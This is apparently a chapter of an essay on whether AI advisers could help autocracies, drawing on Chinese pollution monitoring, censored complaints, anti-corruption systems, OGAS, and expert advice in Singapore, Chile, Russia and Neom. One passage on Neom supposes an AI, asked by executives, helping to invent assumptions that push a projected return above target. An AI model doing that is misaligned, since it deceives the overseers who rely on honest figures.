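Advisers can reduce part of autocracies' competence disadvantage only if they get the facts. China and the Soviet Union both built or planned systems to send facts to the top leadership without relying on what officials reported. Records from some of these systems show what officials had been hiding.

### Air pollution in Chinese cities

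Air pollution is a good test because satellites can measure it without help from local officials. Until about 2012, Chinese cities had few monitors and reported their own "blue sky days", on which pollution stayed below a set limit. Earlier research on this period found suspiciously many readings just below the limit, according to slides published by ABFER (2026), an Asian network of economists.

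The central government then had nearly every city install automatic pollution monitors, and cities switched to them on different days. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) made 654 separate comparisons of readings before and after the switch. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Changes in weather or factory output cannot easily explain this, because they would have had to happen in each city on the day it switched.

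If the automated readings were right, a city with a true pollution level of 135 had been reporting 100, leaving out about a quarter. Poor equipment may account for some of the gap, but the blue-sky pattern suggests that officials also cheated. Residents hadn't known how bad the air was either, and after automation they searched online more often for face masks and air filters.

Officials who could no longer alter pollution figures could still tamper with the air around the sensors. They commonly sprayed water nearby, according to *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026). In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes removed it when the readings became too low to be believable. On badly polluted days, local stations in four of five cities reported less pollution than US-run monitors.

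In late 2015 the environment ministry took control of the stations from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It expected local governments to try to influence the firms, so it gave each firm cities scattered across several provinces and paid the running costs itself. But cities also bought their own monitoring equipment and services, and they could buy these from the firm that ran their stations.

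Fisman and colleagues studied pairs of cities and firms that did business at some point between 2015 and 2018. After the reform, the chance that a city gave its own monitoring firm a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five firms. The starting rate was 12.5%. The increase appeared only where the city's leader was still young enough for promotion.

Once a city had signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution, while satellite estimates for the same places did not change. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that this collusion undid 65% to 130% of any improvement the reform brought in these cities. The false readings also led local regulators to punish fewer air polluters within 15 kilometres of a station, though they were no more lenient about noise or water pollution.

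The cities chose whether to sign, and those that did were larger and more polluted, so the comparison may be biased. Satellite estimates are also less precise than readings from ground stations. Fisman and colleagues think the bias probably makes the effect look too small, because a firm that hopes for a contract may lower its readings before it gets one.

An AI adviser with the same satellite data and purchasing records could repeat this comparison every week and name the cities. The ruler would still have to act on the results, for example by forbidding firms to sell to the cities they monitor. Beijing did not impose such a ban. Fisman and colleagues know of no public discussion of why, but they suggest that a ban might have discouraged firms from bidding for the monitoring work.

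### Complaints that the province never saw

A government can also bypass its officials by letting citizens complain directly. China has complaint websites, telephone hotlines and petition offices, and people post many more complaints on social media. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, used emails leaked from the propaganda department of one prefecture to study what happened to such posts. The department had to monitor online complaints and report them to the province. Between January and November 2014 it recorded 1,412 complaints and reported 590 of them.

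| What the complaint was about | Recorded | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing in counties where prefecture leaders had ties | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Wrongdoing in other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| All complaints | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |

Leaders counted as having ties to a county if at least two of them had been born or worked there. The department forwarded a complaint that police in one county had tortured suspects, but withheld a similarly serious complaint that officers in another county had severely beaten citizens.

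The department left things out of its regular reports but forged nothing. Omissions are harder to punish than invented figures. The department's head owed his promotion to the prefecture's leaders, so he had little reason to embarrass them.

Complaints about the prefecture's own wrongdoing were still less likely to be reported to the province after Pan and Chen allowed for several other explanations, including that the department was leaving out trivial matters. That explanation also seems weak because one purpose of the reports was to identify bad officials, and complaints that affected many people were less likely to be reported than those that affected a single household. The difference between the two groups of counties is less certain.

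These emails come from one prefecture, and provincial leaders may have heard about some of the complaints by telephone or from other offices. But the incentives were common. Pan and Chen found the same pattern of career ambitions in 45 of the 54 prefectures they sampled across China.

An AI could help a great deal here. Most of the complaints that the department withheld were still on public websites, which the prefecture had no power to censor. The province could have read them but mostly relied on the reports. Pan and Chen cite an estimate that finding three years' worth of strikes in Weibo posts would take 2,080 hours of human work, about a year for one full-time employee. A capable AI could do that quickly and cheaply, and compare the posts with what the prefecture had passed on.

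Local officials would then have more reason to stop people from complaining. They have already misused automated systems for similar purposes. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe how depositors caught up in a 2022 banking scandal in Henan province wanted to travel to a protest. Travel during the pandemic depended on a colour-coded health status, and officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red. Anyone who relied on the codes would have concluded that these people were a health risk.

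### An anti-corruption system that some counties switched off

Officials can also refuse to let a machine search their records. Around 2012, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies began using a system that its researchers called "Zero Trust". Chen described it in a 2019 South China Morning Post article, *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*. The system could search more than 150 protected government databases for warning signs, such as a jump in an official's savings or a relative's bid for a public contract. If it calculated that corruption was likely enough, it alerted the authorities.

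The system could also catch some false data by comparing sources. For example, if officials had received money for a village road, satellite images could show whether the road had been built. By the time of Chen's article, the system had caught 8,721 government employees. Most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment.

The trial covered only 30 counties and cities, in relatively poor and remote regions, because its organisers wanted to avoid large-scale resistance from powerful officials. Even so, at least three local governments in Hunan province stopped using the technology, according to researchers on the project. The article does not establish that the technology was too efficient, the possibility raised in its headline. One researcher said only that the governments "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology", and none of them responded to requests for comment.

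Other possible reasons were that the system could not explain its conclusions well and that some officials doubted it had a legal right to access sensitive databases. The figure of 8,721 does not show how accurate the system was, because Chen does not report how many accusations were false or how many cases investigators would have found without it.

A more capable AI could explain itself better, but that would make it more threatening to anyone with something to hide. A ruler could overcome some of their resistance by force. A party official in one county said that nobody gave the system data willingly, but officials usually complied "with a bit of pressure". The ruler might not want to pressure everyone, though, because he may depend on some of those officials to stay in power.

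China's leaders are still pursuing the use of AI against corruption. In January 2026, the state newspaper China Daily reported that the top anti-corruption authorities were expanding their use of AI and big data (Yang Zekun's *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*). *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam 2025) describes the Chinese model DeepSeek as one of the tools. In Zhejiang province, investigators detained an administrator of state assets in January 2025 after AI flagged problems in several public tenders. He had taken bribes to pay off members of the committees that reviewed bids, according to a state television series cited in The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. Official success stories like this show that AI can find corruption in records it is allowed to read, but they provide little evidence about records that officials withhold.

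### The Soviet network that nobody would share

Soviet ministries blocked a much larger system before it was built. In the early 1960s the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a national network for managing the economy, later known by its Russian initials, OGAS. It would have connected a computer centre in Moscow to as many as 200 regional centres and 20,000 local terminals over telephone lines. Planners could have followed production as it happened, without waiting for each level of the administration to add up the figures from the level below.

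The historian Benjamin Peters recounts the Soviet attempt to build a national computer network in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016). The finance ministry and the Central Statistical Administration competed for control of the project, since whoever ran the network would know what the other institutions were doing. In October 1970 the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it before the Politburo, the party's highest committee, which declined to approve the full plan. Ministries then built separate computer systems, many of which could not exchange data.

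OGAS therefore never tested Hayek's claim that a central planner could not gather the knowledge it needed. It might have failed anyway, because Soviet computers were weak and the network would have transmitted false figures like those Larionov's officials reported from Ryazan. But the dispute shows that information can fail to reach the top even when no one is hiding a crime, because an institution may protect its data to keep the influence the data give it.

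This kind of obstruction may be easier to overcome under personal rule. A dictator who doesn't need the ministries' consent can order them all to connect, while leaders who share power have to bargain. An AI adviser might therefore get better access to government records in a personalist autocracy than in an institutionalised one, though the ruler's subordinates would also have more to fear from what it found.

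### What frightened people leave out

A ruler needs to know what the public thinks as well as what officials have done, and repression makes public opinion harder to learn. Farrell points out that some regimes run opinion polls that only officials may read, because they want to know what citizens think without letting citizens learn one another's views.

Eddie Yang, the political scientist who tested censorship software on Weibo posts, calls this problem the "digital dictator's dilemma". In his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, he reports that the software was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell most during crises, when people said what they really thought and a regime would most need accurate results.

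Adding posts from freer countries helped Yang's software. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also describes foreign posts as a possible but limited source of examples, and warns that users in China keep inventing new puns and euphemisms to avoid detection.

Yang and Roberts (2023) argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censorship and propaganda in autocracies can also affect AI developed in democracies, because it learns partly from the same texts. An autocrat who bought a foreign model might therefore find some of his own propaganda in its answers. Elsewhere, Yang argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data will not be enough to solve this problem.

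Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that even a superhuman AI could not reliably infer what people hide, partly because serious opponents are rare. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million are real threats, and a system correctly classifies 99% of the threats and 99% of everyone else. It would catch about 99 threats but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about 1% of those flagged would be real threats.

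They write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. But the result depends on the 99%. If the system made only one mistake per million people, it would flag nearly all the threats and about one innocent person. The real issue is whether the data contain enough information for such accuracy. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this easier to see:

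new odds that someone is an opponent = old odds × (how often opponents show a sign / how often other people show it)

If opponents and supporters attend the same parade equally often, the fraction is 1 and the AI learns nothing from attendance, however intelligent it is. But people may reveal a little through what they search for, who they call or which streets they avoid. Suppose one person in 10,000 is an opponent, and each sign is twice as common among opponents as among supporters. Someone who shows ten independent signs would then have about a 9% chance of being an opponent, and someone who shows twenty would have about a 99% chance. An AI that could find and combine many weak signs might therefore identify opponents whom human police and present software miss.

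Real signs are rarely independent, though. Someone who telephones a dissident cousin probably visits him too, so the second sign adds little. To learn which signs matter, the AI also needs cases where the truth came out. Arrest records are a poor guide, because the police arrest the people they already suspect. Once people notice which signs get them into trouble, they will avoid them, and Anastasopoulos and Lian give the examples of leaving phones at home and using coded language.

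For many decisions, a ruler needs to know only how many people disagree with him. Survey researchers can estimate this without asking anyone to admit it. They show half of the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus "I oppose the war", then ask each person only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.5 and 1.9, about 40% oppose the war. An AI could run such surveys cheaply and often.

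The method works only if people believe that nobody can identify them. A government known to use AI to work out individuals' opinions would find it hard to convince them of that. The ruler may therefore have to choose between using AI to track down opponents and using it to measure opposition.

### Lit windows and nuclear war

Foreign governments hide their intentions too, and the Soviet Union tried to infer them from things its agents could count. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began an operation called RYaN, after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB told officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise strike, such as lights on late at night in defence ministries or unusual blood drives.

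Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues were sceptical. They still reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow took the reports seriously and asked for more. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe similar incentives in surveillance today. Local officials may exaggerate threats when leaders demand vigilance and report too few when leaders demand stability.

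The KGB also had a computer model that used about 40,000 pieces of data to calculate Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength, according to a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015. The KGB regarded 60% as the minimum for safety, and by 1984 the result had fallen to 45%. Soviet analysts treated this as a measure of danger, on the theory that the United States might attack if it was far enough ahead. But even an accurate figure could not have shown whether the United States wanted to attack.

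A better adviser would have asked how often the windows were lit when nothing was happening. It would also have noticed that officers sent alarming reports whether or not they saw any danger, so the reports were nearly worthless by the formula above. It could have told the leadership to worry less. But to show that no attack was coming, it would have needed evidence from people who knew American plans, and they had good reason not to talk to the KGB.

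### Facts that need a willing witness

A sensor can record how many cattle are in a field, how much grain a train carries, whether a road exists or how dirty the air is. Officials can tamper with one sensor, as they did in Xi'an, but a capable AI can compare its readings with those from other sensors, and falsifying them all consistently is much harder. Such checks would have made the Ryazan fraud very difficult to sustain.

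Other facts depend on what someone would do in a situation that has not happened yet. Talgatova (2026) notes in *Information Control in Autocracies* that autocrats need credible information about the elite's intentions as well as the public's grievances. No camera can record whether a general would obey an order to fire on a crowd, or whether a farmer would plant more if he trusted the government not to raise his taxes. An AI could make a better guess than a human adviser, especially if it knew how similar people had behaved. To improve much on that guess, it would need the general or the farmer to answer honestly, and both would first consider what the ruler might do with the answer.

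## Autocracies that had strong expert advice

Several autocrats have given able economists great influence. Their countries are the closest historical test of what happens when an autocracy gets better advice but its ruler stays hard to remove. Some of these countries became rich. In others, good experts served in the same government as people who made disastrous decisions.

### Singapore

When the People's Action Party took office in 1959, Singapore was a trading port with high unemployment and little industry. Its finance minister, Goh Keng Swee, had a doctorate from the London School of Economics. In 1960 the Dutch economist Albert Winsemius led a United Nations mission to Singapore, and he advised the government until 1984. Both men wanted to attract foreign manufacturers, and in 1961 the government set up an Economic Development Board to find them and provide sites. Goh could carry out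 his own advice because he was one of the most powerful politicians in the country.

Singapore became one of the richest countries in Asia within a generation. Foreign firms also gave the government honest feedback, since they could build their factories elsewhere if Singapore's ports or courts were worse than officials claimed.

The government did less well with births. In 1972 it began telling families to stop at two children. In the mid-1970s fertility fell below the level needed to keep the population stable, but the government waited until 1987 to start encouraging larger families, even though it had accurate birth statistics all along.

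It dropped another policy much faster. In 1984 it gave the children of some university-educated mothers priority in school admissions. At the election that December, the PAP's share of the vote fell from about 78% to 65%, and the government ended the scheme the next year. The party was never in danger of losing power, but it still learned from the election that many voters were unhappy.

### South Korea

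General Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in May 1961 and created an Economic Planning Board two months later. The board drew up five-year plans and controlled the budget. From the end of 1963 its head was also deputy prime minister, which put him above the other economic ministers. Exports rose from about $100 million in 1964 to $10 billion in 1977.

Park chaired regular meetings at which officials and businessmen went through the latest export results, and state-controlled banks lent cheaply to firms that exported. The export results gave him better information than Khrushchev had from Ryazan, because a Korean firm could export only what a foreigner was willing to pay for. An AI adviser could suggest other targets that outsiders check in this way, though much of what a government does has no foreign customer.

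The planners had influence only while Park agreed with them. In 1973 he began a drive to build steel, shipbuilding, chemicals and other heavy industries, partly because he doubted that American troops would stay to protect South Korea. Many of the board's economists were sceptical, so he ran the programme from his own office. By the end of the decade the country had high inflation and many underused factories. In April 1979 the board finally won approval for a plan to stabilise the economy. Economists still disagree about whether the drive was a mistake, because some of the industries it favoured later became world leaders.

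The planners also had no authority over politics. In 1972 Park imposed a constitution that let him rule indefinitely. In October 1979, after large protests, the head of his intelligence service shot him dead.

### Spain in 1959

After winning the Spanish Civil War in 1939, Francisco Franco tried to make Spain self-sufficient. His government controlled imports, prices and investment, and the economy stagnated for much of the 1940s. By 1959 the country had almost run out of foreign currency.

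Franco had appointed several technocrats two years earlier, including Mariano Navarro Rubio as finance minister and Alberto Ullastres as commerce minister. They prepared a Stabilisation Plan with the Bank of Spain's economist Joan Sardà and officials from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The plan cut public spending, devalued the peseta from 42 to 60 to the dollar, and opened the country to more trade and foreign investment. After a short recession, the economy grew by roughly 7% a year until the early 1970s. Tourism, money sent home by emigrants and the boom in the rest of western Europe also contributed to this growth.

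Franco had evidence that self-sufficiency was failing, because Spaniards had lived with rationing for years. But he distrusted liberal economics, and he accepted the 1959 Stabilization Plan reluctantly, once the alternative was bankruptcy. Spain therefore kept a bad policy for two decades before expert advice helped to end it.

One of the technocrats, Laureano López Rodó, also influenced the succession. He lobbied for Prince Juan Carlos, whom Franco named as his successor in 1969. After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos helped dismantle the dictatorship, which was good for Spain but not what Franco had wanted.

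### Chile under Pinochet

General Augusto Pinochet took power in Chile in a coup in September 1973, when inflation was out of control. By the mid-1970s, economists trained at the University of Chicago, the "Chicago Boys", held the most important economic posts. They removed price controls, cut tariffs, sold state companies and introduced private pensions. Inflation fell from about 700% a year in mid-1974 to under 10%, and the economy grew by an average of 8% a year from 1976 to 1980.

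They also made a serious mistake of their own. In 1979 the finance minister, Sergio de Castro, fixed the peso's value against the dollar. Prices in Chile kept rising, which made Chilean exports less competitive, and the peso seemed safe, which encouraged people to borrow in dollars. In the crisis of 1982–83, output fell by about 14% and the state had to take over the two biggest banks. The policy failed even though de Castro had expertise and accurate information.

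Whether Chile gained overall depends on what would have happened without the coup. To estimate that, Escalante (2022), in *The Influence of Pinochet on the Chilean Miracle*, used the synthetic control method. No single country was enough like Chile to serve as a comparison, so he built an artificial one from a weighted average of others. A computer chose the weights so that the mixture resembled Chile in income, schooling, trade and population growth before the coup. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The estimated effect in each later year is then:

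Chile's income − (0.532 × Panama's + 0.436 × Uruguay's + 0.032 × Argentina's)

By 1975, Chile's GDP per person was almost $1,500 below that of its synthetic twin, in constant dollars. That was a large gap, since Chile's GDP per person had averaged about $4,000 before the coup. The gap stayed at around $1,000 until 1983 and then narrowed, and Chile overtook its twin only in 1988, fifteen years after the coup. To check whether such gaps are common, Escalante also built a twin for each of the other countries, and few of them had diverged as much. But Chile's gap was no longer statistically significant in the last years he studied.

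Panama is an odd match for Chile. In 1972, exports and imports came to about 23% of Chile's GDP, compared with about 75% for its synthetic twin. In a second version, Escalante used older data and a wider choice of countries, and got a twin that traded much more like Chile. Chile was even further behind this twin, by about $2,500 in 1975.

A more serious problem is that Chile was already in trouble before Pinochet took power. Ormeno and Korolev (2024), in *Synthetic Control Method with Pre-Trends*, repeated the analysis as if the coup had happened in 1970. Chile fell behind its synthetic twin by 1972, while the elected socialist Salvador Allende was still president. Some of the loss that Escalante attributes to Pinochet may therefore have come from the crisis he inherited.

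Ormeno and Korolev then tried a pool of 87 countries and matched them to Chile over only the five years before the coup. The new twin's income followed Chile's until about 1980 and then fell below it, so the large early loss disappeared. But this twin consisted mostly of Niger, Nigeria, Kenya and the Bahamas. With 87 countries to choose from and only five years to match, some mixture will nearly always fit by accident. Ormeno and Korolev warn against relying on their own estimate or the earlier ones.

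The Archbridge Institute's *Chicago Boys* (2026), a policy brief by the economists Bryan McCannon and Bira Zhahadai, gives the experts much more credit. It compares Chile with a twin drawn from 82 countries, starting in 1982. By 1992, Chile's income per person was 30% higher than the twin's, and by 2019 it was 41% higher.

The starting date matters a great deal. McCannon and Zhahadai say that the military government pursued central planning before 1982, but they also write that the Chicago economists took key posts in the mid-1970s. Starting in 1982 leaves out the slump of 1975 and credits the reforms with the recovery from the crash of 1982–83. That recovery also followed some retreats from the economists' programme. Ormeno and Korolev recount that the government gave up the fixed exchange rate, brought back some tariffs and regulated finance more strictly. Chile was also a democracy for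 most of the years from 1982 to 2019.

The evidence does not support the claim that expert advice quickly made Pinochet's Chile richer than it would otherwise have been. It is compatible with some of the reforms making the country richer later, after the government had corrected the worst mistakes. Escalante (2025) argues that Chile grew because its governments credibly promised not to seize private wealth, and that democratic governments kept reinforcing this promise. An adviser who recommends such a promise cannot make investors believe it.

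The economists influenced only economic policy. The regime tortured tens of thousands of people. The Nation's *The United States Didn't Just Help Topple Allende* quotes de Castro, a minister during the most brutal years, as saying he knew nothing about the killings and disappearances.

### Russia's central bank

Elvira Nabiullina has run Russia's central bank since 2013. She let the rouble float in 2014, closed hundreds of weak banks and brought inflation down to record lows. Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and by most accounts very few economic officials knew beforehand.

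Western governments responded by freezing about $300 billion of the central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. On 28 February the bank raised its main interest rate from 9.5% to 20%, and Russia restricted transfers of money abroad. The rouble recovered within about two months. Many forecasters had expected output to fall by about 10% that year, but official figures show a fall of one or two percent. High oil and gas prices helped a great deal, and the official figures may understate the fall, since a government at war has reasons to make its economy look strong.

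Nabiullina's skill did not prevent the invasion, and it may have made it easier for Putin to continue the war. A currency crisis had forced Franco to change policy in 1959, and by preventing a similar crisis in 2022, the central bank spared Putin that pressure. Experts who are good at limiting the damage from a ruler's mistakes can prolong those mistakes, and an AI adviser would presumably limit the damage better than any central banker.

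### Neom's consultants

Expensive advice can also become part of the deception. In 2017 Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs Neom's board, announced Neom, a development in the country's north-western desert. Its centrepiece was the Line, a pair of mirrored skyscrapers 170 kilometres long that would eventually house nine million people. The consultancy McKinsey worked on the plans. It charged more than $130 million in a single year, according to The Wall Street Journal's *What Went Wrong at Saudi Arabia’s Futuristic Metropolis in the Desert*.

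The newspaper obtained an internal audit of more than 100 pages, marked "final draft", that board members had received in spring 2024. The auditors reported "evidence of deliberate manipulation" of Neom's finances by some managers. They wrote that executives, sometimes with McKinsey's help, had put unrealistic assumptions into the business plan to justify rising costs.

An internal presentation about Trojena, the planned ski resort, shows how this could work. In 2023 a review found that the resort's costs had risen by more than $10 billion. The expected yearly return fell to 7%, below the target of about 9%. Planners then raised the assumed price of a night in a luxury tent from $216 to $704, and that of a room in a "boutique hiking hotel" from $489 to $1,866. These and other changes raised the expected return to 9.3%.

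The auditors found that a manager on another Neom project, the island resort of Sindalah, had lost their post after questioning cost estimates. The executive in charge of Neom's overall vision had written to colleagues and consultants that they "must not proactively mention cost at all". McKinsey validated Sindalah's financial projections after a separate adviser refused to. McKinsey denies any involvement in manipulating financial reports, and Neom says the newspaper misinterpreted the figures. A lawyer for the executive said the work at Neom was done with total honesty.

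As in Ryazan, some of the pressure came from the top. Neom's staff repeatedly urged executives to cut the towers' height from about 1,640 feet to 1,000 to save money, but board minutes show that the prince refused and told them to find savings elsewhere.

An AI working for the prince could have flagged within minutes that the price of a tent had more than tripled. But if the executives had controlled the AI and asked it to get the return above 9%, it might have helped them find assumptions that produced that figure. The prince would also have had to want an honest estimate, which would have counted against the design he preferred.

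The project has shrunk after more than $50 billion of spending. In May, *Saudi’s NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030* (Martin, 2026) reported that Neom had stopped further work on the Line until after 2030 at the earliest. Its target for residents by 2030 has fallen from 1.5 million to 300,000 and then to at most 100,000. Neom plans to spend about $3 billion on its port and industrial city, where it also hopes to attract data centres. In October, *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue* (Gulf Times, 2026) carried a Reuters report that the country was also shelving a $2.5 billion stadium at Neom. Ending contracts early could cost another $16 billion by 2030, according to Fakti's *The Line megaproject has been frozen until 2030*, though that figure is second-hand and depends on negotiations.

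Officially, this is a delay. In Khaleej Times' *Some Neom projects have been delayed, not cancelled, says Saudi PIF chief* (2026), the head of the sovereign wealth fund that owns Neom says no project has been cancelled, but also that the Line is "not a must have". An opinion column, Arab News' *From Neom to wartime logistics, Saudi Arabia has learned to pivot* (2026), praises the government for changing course decisively and not treating the original plan as fixed.

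The change came around nine years after the announcement and two years after the audit. Martin attributes it to growing budget deficits, disappointing foreign investment and doubts about the projects' feasibility, all of which predate the Iran war that later hurt the economy. The column has a point, because some rulers would have carried on even as money ran out, but a good adviser ought to bring the correction sooner.

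### The cases against the four failures

| Case | Information | Judgment | Incentives | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Good, with foreign investors as a check | Strong on industry, weaker on births | The PAP wanted broad support and provided housing and schools | Ten years late on births, but quick after the 1984 election |
| South Korea | Good on exports | Strong, though the heavy-industry drive is disputed | Growth and industry also served Park's security | Planners regained influence after about six years |
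| Spain | Shortages were obvious | Poor until 1957–59, then much better | Franco put his regime's survival first | Self-sufficiency lasted two decades |
| Chile | Mostly adequate on the economy | Mixed, with a costly exchange-rate error | Reformers had a free hand, while repression continued | Policy changed after the 1982–83 crash |
| Russia | Good on finance, poor on Ukraine | Strong at the central bank, disastrous on the war | Putin bore little of the war's cost himself | Nobody in the government could overrule him |
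| Neom | Executives hid costs, according to the auditors | The prince insisted on impractical designs | Executives and consultants gained from continuing | Large cuts only when money became scarce |

The experts influenced judgment most, and only within the field the ruler had assigned them. Rulers usually changed course because of something an adviser could not supply, such as an election result or an empty treasury. The entries under incentives are the least certain, because nobody can observe a ruler's motives directly and a policy that helps the country may also help the ruler.

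### Why the successes are misleading

People remember Singapore and South Korea because they succeeded. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 autocrats appoint first-rate economists and 10 of their countries boom, while 200 others do not and 40 of their countries boom. The economists made no difference, because one country in five booms either way. But a historian who studied only the 10 booms with first-rate economists would probably attribute those booms to the economists.

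Rizio and Skali found no more successful autocrats than chance would produce. They mention Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, as a leading example of the benevolent autocrat. They also cite research showing that people credit leaders for a group's results even when the leaders had no control over them.

A fair comparison would include cases like Peru. Its military junta of 1968–75 had its own planners, and many of its officers had studied economic development at a military college. The junta redistributed land, nationalised companies and increased the state's control of the economy. *The Economic Legacy of General Velasco*, by Martinelli and Vega, used the same method as Escalante and found large losses of GDP over two decades. Peru's rulers trusted their planners, but the planners recommended the wrong policies. A superhumanly capable AI would, by assumption, know better, so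 there is good reason to expect more from it than from an average team of experts.

Timing can also make advisers look more effective than they were. Franco turned to economists when his country was nearly bankrupt, and Pinochet did so during very high inflation. Economies often improve after a crisis whoever is in charge. A dictator who puts able economists in charge of the budget also probably cares more about growth than Mobutu did, and might have governed better than Mobutu even with mediocre advisers. If so, the same economists would have achieved much less under Mobutu.

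Blattman and colleagues point out that several of the successful regimes were also institutionalised, including those of Singapore, Thailand and post-Mao China. South Korea is harder to classify, because Park came to power with the army but ruled in an increasingly personal way after 1972. Franco was also a personal ruler for much of his time in office, so Spain is probably the best evidence that experts can help a personalist regime. Neom and the invasion of Ukraine are more typical of what people fear from one-man rule. Because the successful countries had both good experts and some constraints on the ruler, we cannot tell from their growth which mattered more.

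Nearly all the experts dealt with economics. Rulers seldom asked them whether to go to war, how much to repress or who should rule next, and these decisions can undo decades of growth. These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether better advice would improve such decisions. Rulers may also guard these decisions more closely than economic ones, so a finance minister's success does not show that they would listen to an equally able adviser on war.

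Finally, South Korea became a democracy from the late 1980s onwards, as did Taiwan, another dictatorship whose technocrats had overseen rapid growth. Most of South Korea's present income comes from growth since then. Its planners helped make an autocracy richer, but they did not show that an autocracy could match the best-run democracies once the country was rich and harder to manage. Among these cases, only Singapore offers much evidence that one could. But it is a small city-state with unusual advantages as a port, and its elections have given its rulers at least some idea of what voters think.

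### How an AI adviser would differ

An AI could advise on every field at once. In February 2022, an adviser with access to both the central bank's accounts and the intelligence on Ukraine could have warned Putin that Western governments could freeze much of the reserves and that Ukrainians would probably fight. Secrecy made it hard for any human specialist to combine the two. Rulers may also avoid consulting experts about a war because the experts might leak the plan, which an obedient AI would not do. But the warning would have helped only if Putin had listened. Park bypassed his planners when they doubted his industrial drive. An obedient AI might have raised the same doubts and then planned the drive for him anyway.

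Human experts can also resign, or threaten to. Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that Nabiullina had tried to resign and that Putin had refused to let her. When a respected official leaves, investors and other officials learn that something is wrong, so a ruler has some reason to listen to experts before they resign. Experts can also alert others without resigning. Some managers at Neom refused to sign documents endorsing its schedules, which gave anyone who investigated later a place to start. An AI that objected only in private to its user would give others no such warning.

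An AI adviser would also have no standing of its own. The IMF's support gave Spain's lenders more reason to trust the 1959 plan, and Russia's savers had reason to trust Nabiullina because she had brought inflation down before. A statement from an AI that the ruler controls would reassure them about as much as one from the ruler. The experts in Singapore and South Korea also had ministries and budgets to carry out their plans, whereas an AI that only gave advice would depend on officials to do this.

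This lack of standing would make an AI much easier for a frightened ruler to accept than an able minister. He could consult it from his first day in office, before a crisis made him desperate. This is the best reason to think an AI adviser could do more for an autocracy than these experts did. If Franco had had one in 1940 and believed it, Spain might have given up self-sufficiency many years earlier. But the AI would still have had to persuade Franco, who distrusted liberal economics and was not yet running out of money.

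## Removing leaders and correcting mistakes

Franco kept his policy of self-sufficiency for two decades, and Spaniards had no peaceful way to replace him with somebody who would drop it. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that being able to remove a ruler peacefully mattered more than having a good one. In *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988), he asks how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, and complains that political thinkers since Plato have asked who should rule instead. Democracies let a majority vote the government out. Popper claims only that nobody has invented a better procedure, not that the majority is usually right.

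By this standard, an AI adviser addresses the wrong problem. It might make the ruler as wise as Plato wanted, but he would be just as hard to remove if he stopped following its advice.

Popper recognises only two kinds of government, democracies and dictatorships that nobody can remove without bloodshed. Khrushchev's fall does not fit this division, because his colleagues voted him out in 1964 and he retired on a pension. An institutionalised autocracy can therefore pass part of Popper's test. Popper also thinks some democracies do poorly on it, because under proportional representation a large party that has just lost many votes can often stay in office by finding a small coalition partner.

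### Famine and the free press

The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. India had famines under British rule until 1943, but they stopped after independence. Sen argues that famines are easy to prevent, because the victims are mostly poor people who could buy food if the government gave them paid work. India did this in 1973, as did Botswana and Zimbabwe in the early 1980s.

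A free press tells the government that people are hungry, and elections give it a reason to act. An AI adviser with access to the facts could report the hunger, perhaps faster than newspapers, but it could not supply the political incentive to respond, which Sen gives more weight. He criticises economic technocrats for recommending market incentives while ignoring political ones.

The rule may have exceptions. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) challenges it with the case of the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, when India had elections and a free press. Whether Bihar counts as an exception depends on how many deaths make a famine "substantial". Independent India also differed from British India in more than its elections, so comparing the two cannot show that democracy alone ended the famines. But no democracy has had a famine comparable to China's in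 1959–61.

### When rulers die in office

Where nobody can vote a ruler out, his death may be the first chance to change course. Deaths are also useful to researchers because, unlike many changes of government, a heart attack or a plane crash usually has nothing to do with the economy.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since a crisis may prompt an assassination, and had enough data to study 57 of the remaining deaths. For each, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, excluding the year of the death.

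Growth fluctuates anyway, so some change is normal. Jones and Olken therefore calculated a ratio, J, which compares the squared changes in growth around leaders' deaths with the squared changes that each country's usual fluctuations would produce. If leaders made no difference, J should be about 1. It was 1.31 for all leaders and 1.62 for autocrats. In democracies they detected no effect. From J they could estimate how much a leader matters:

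effect of one standard deviation in leader quality = s × √((J − 1) / T)

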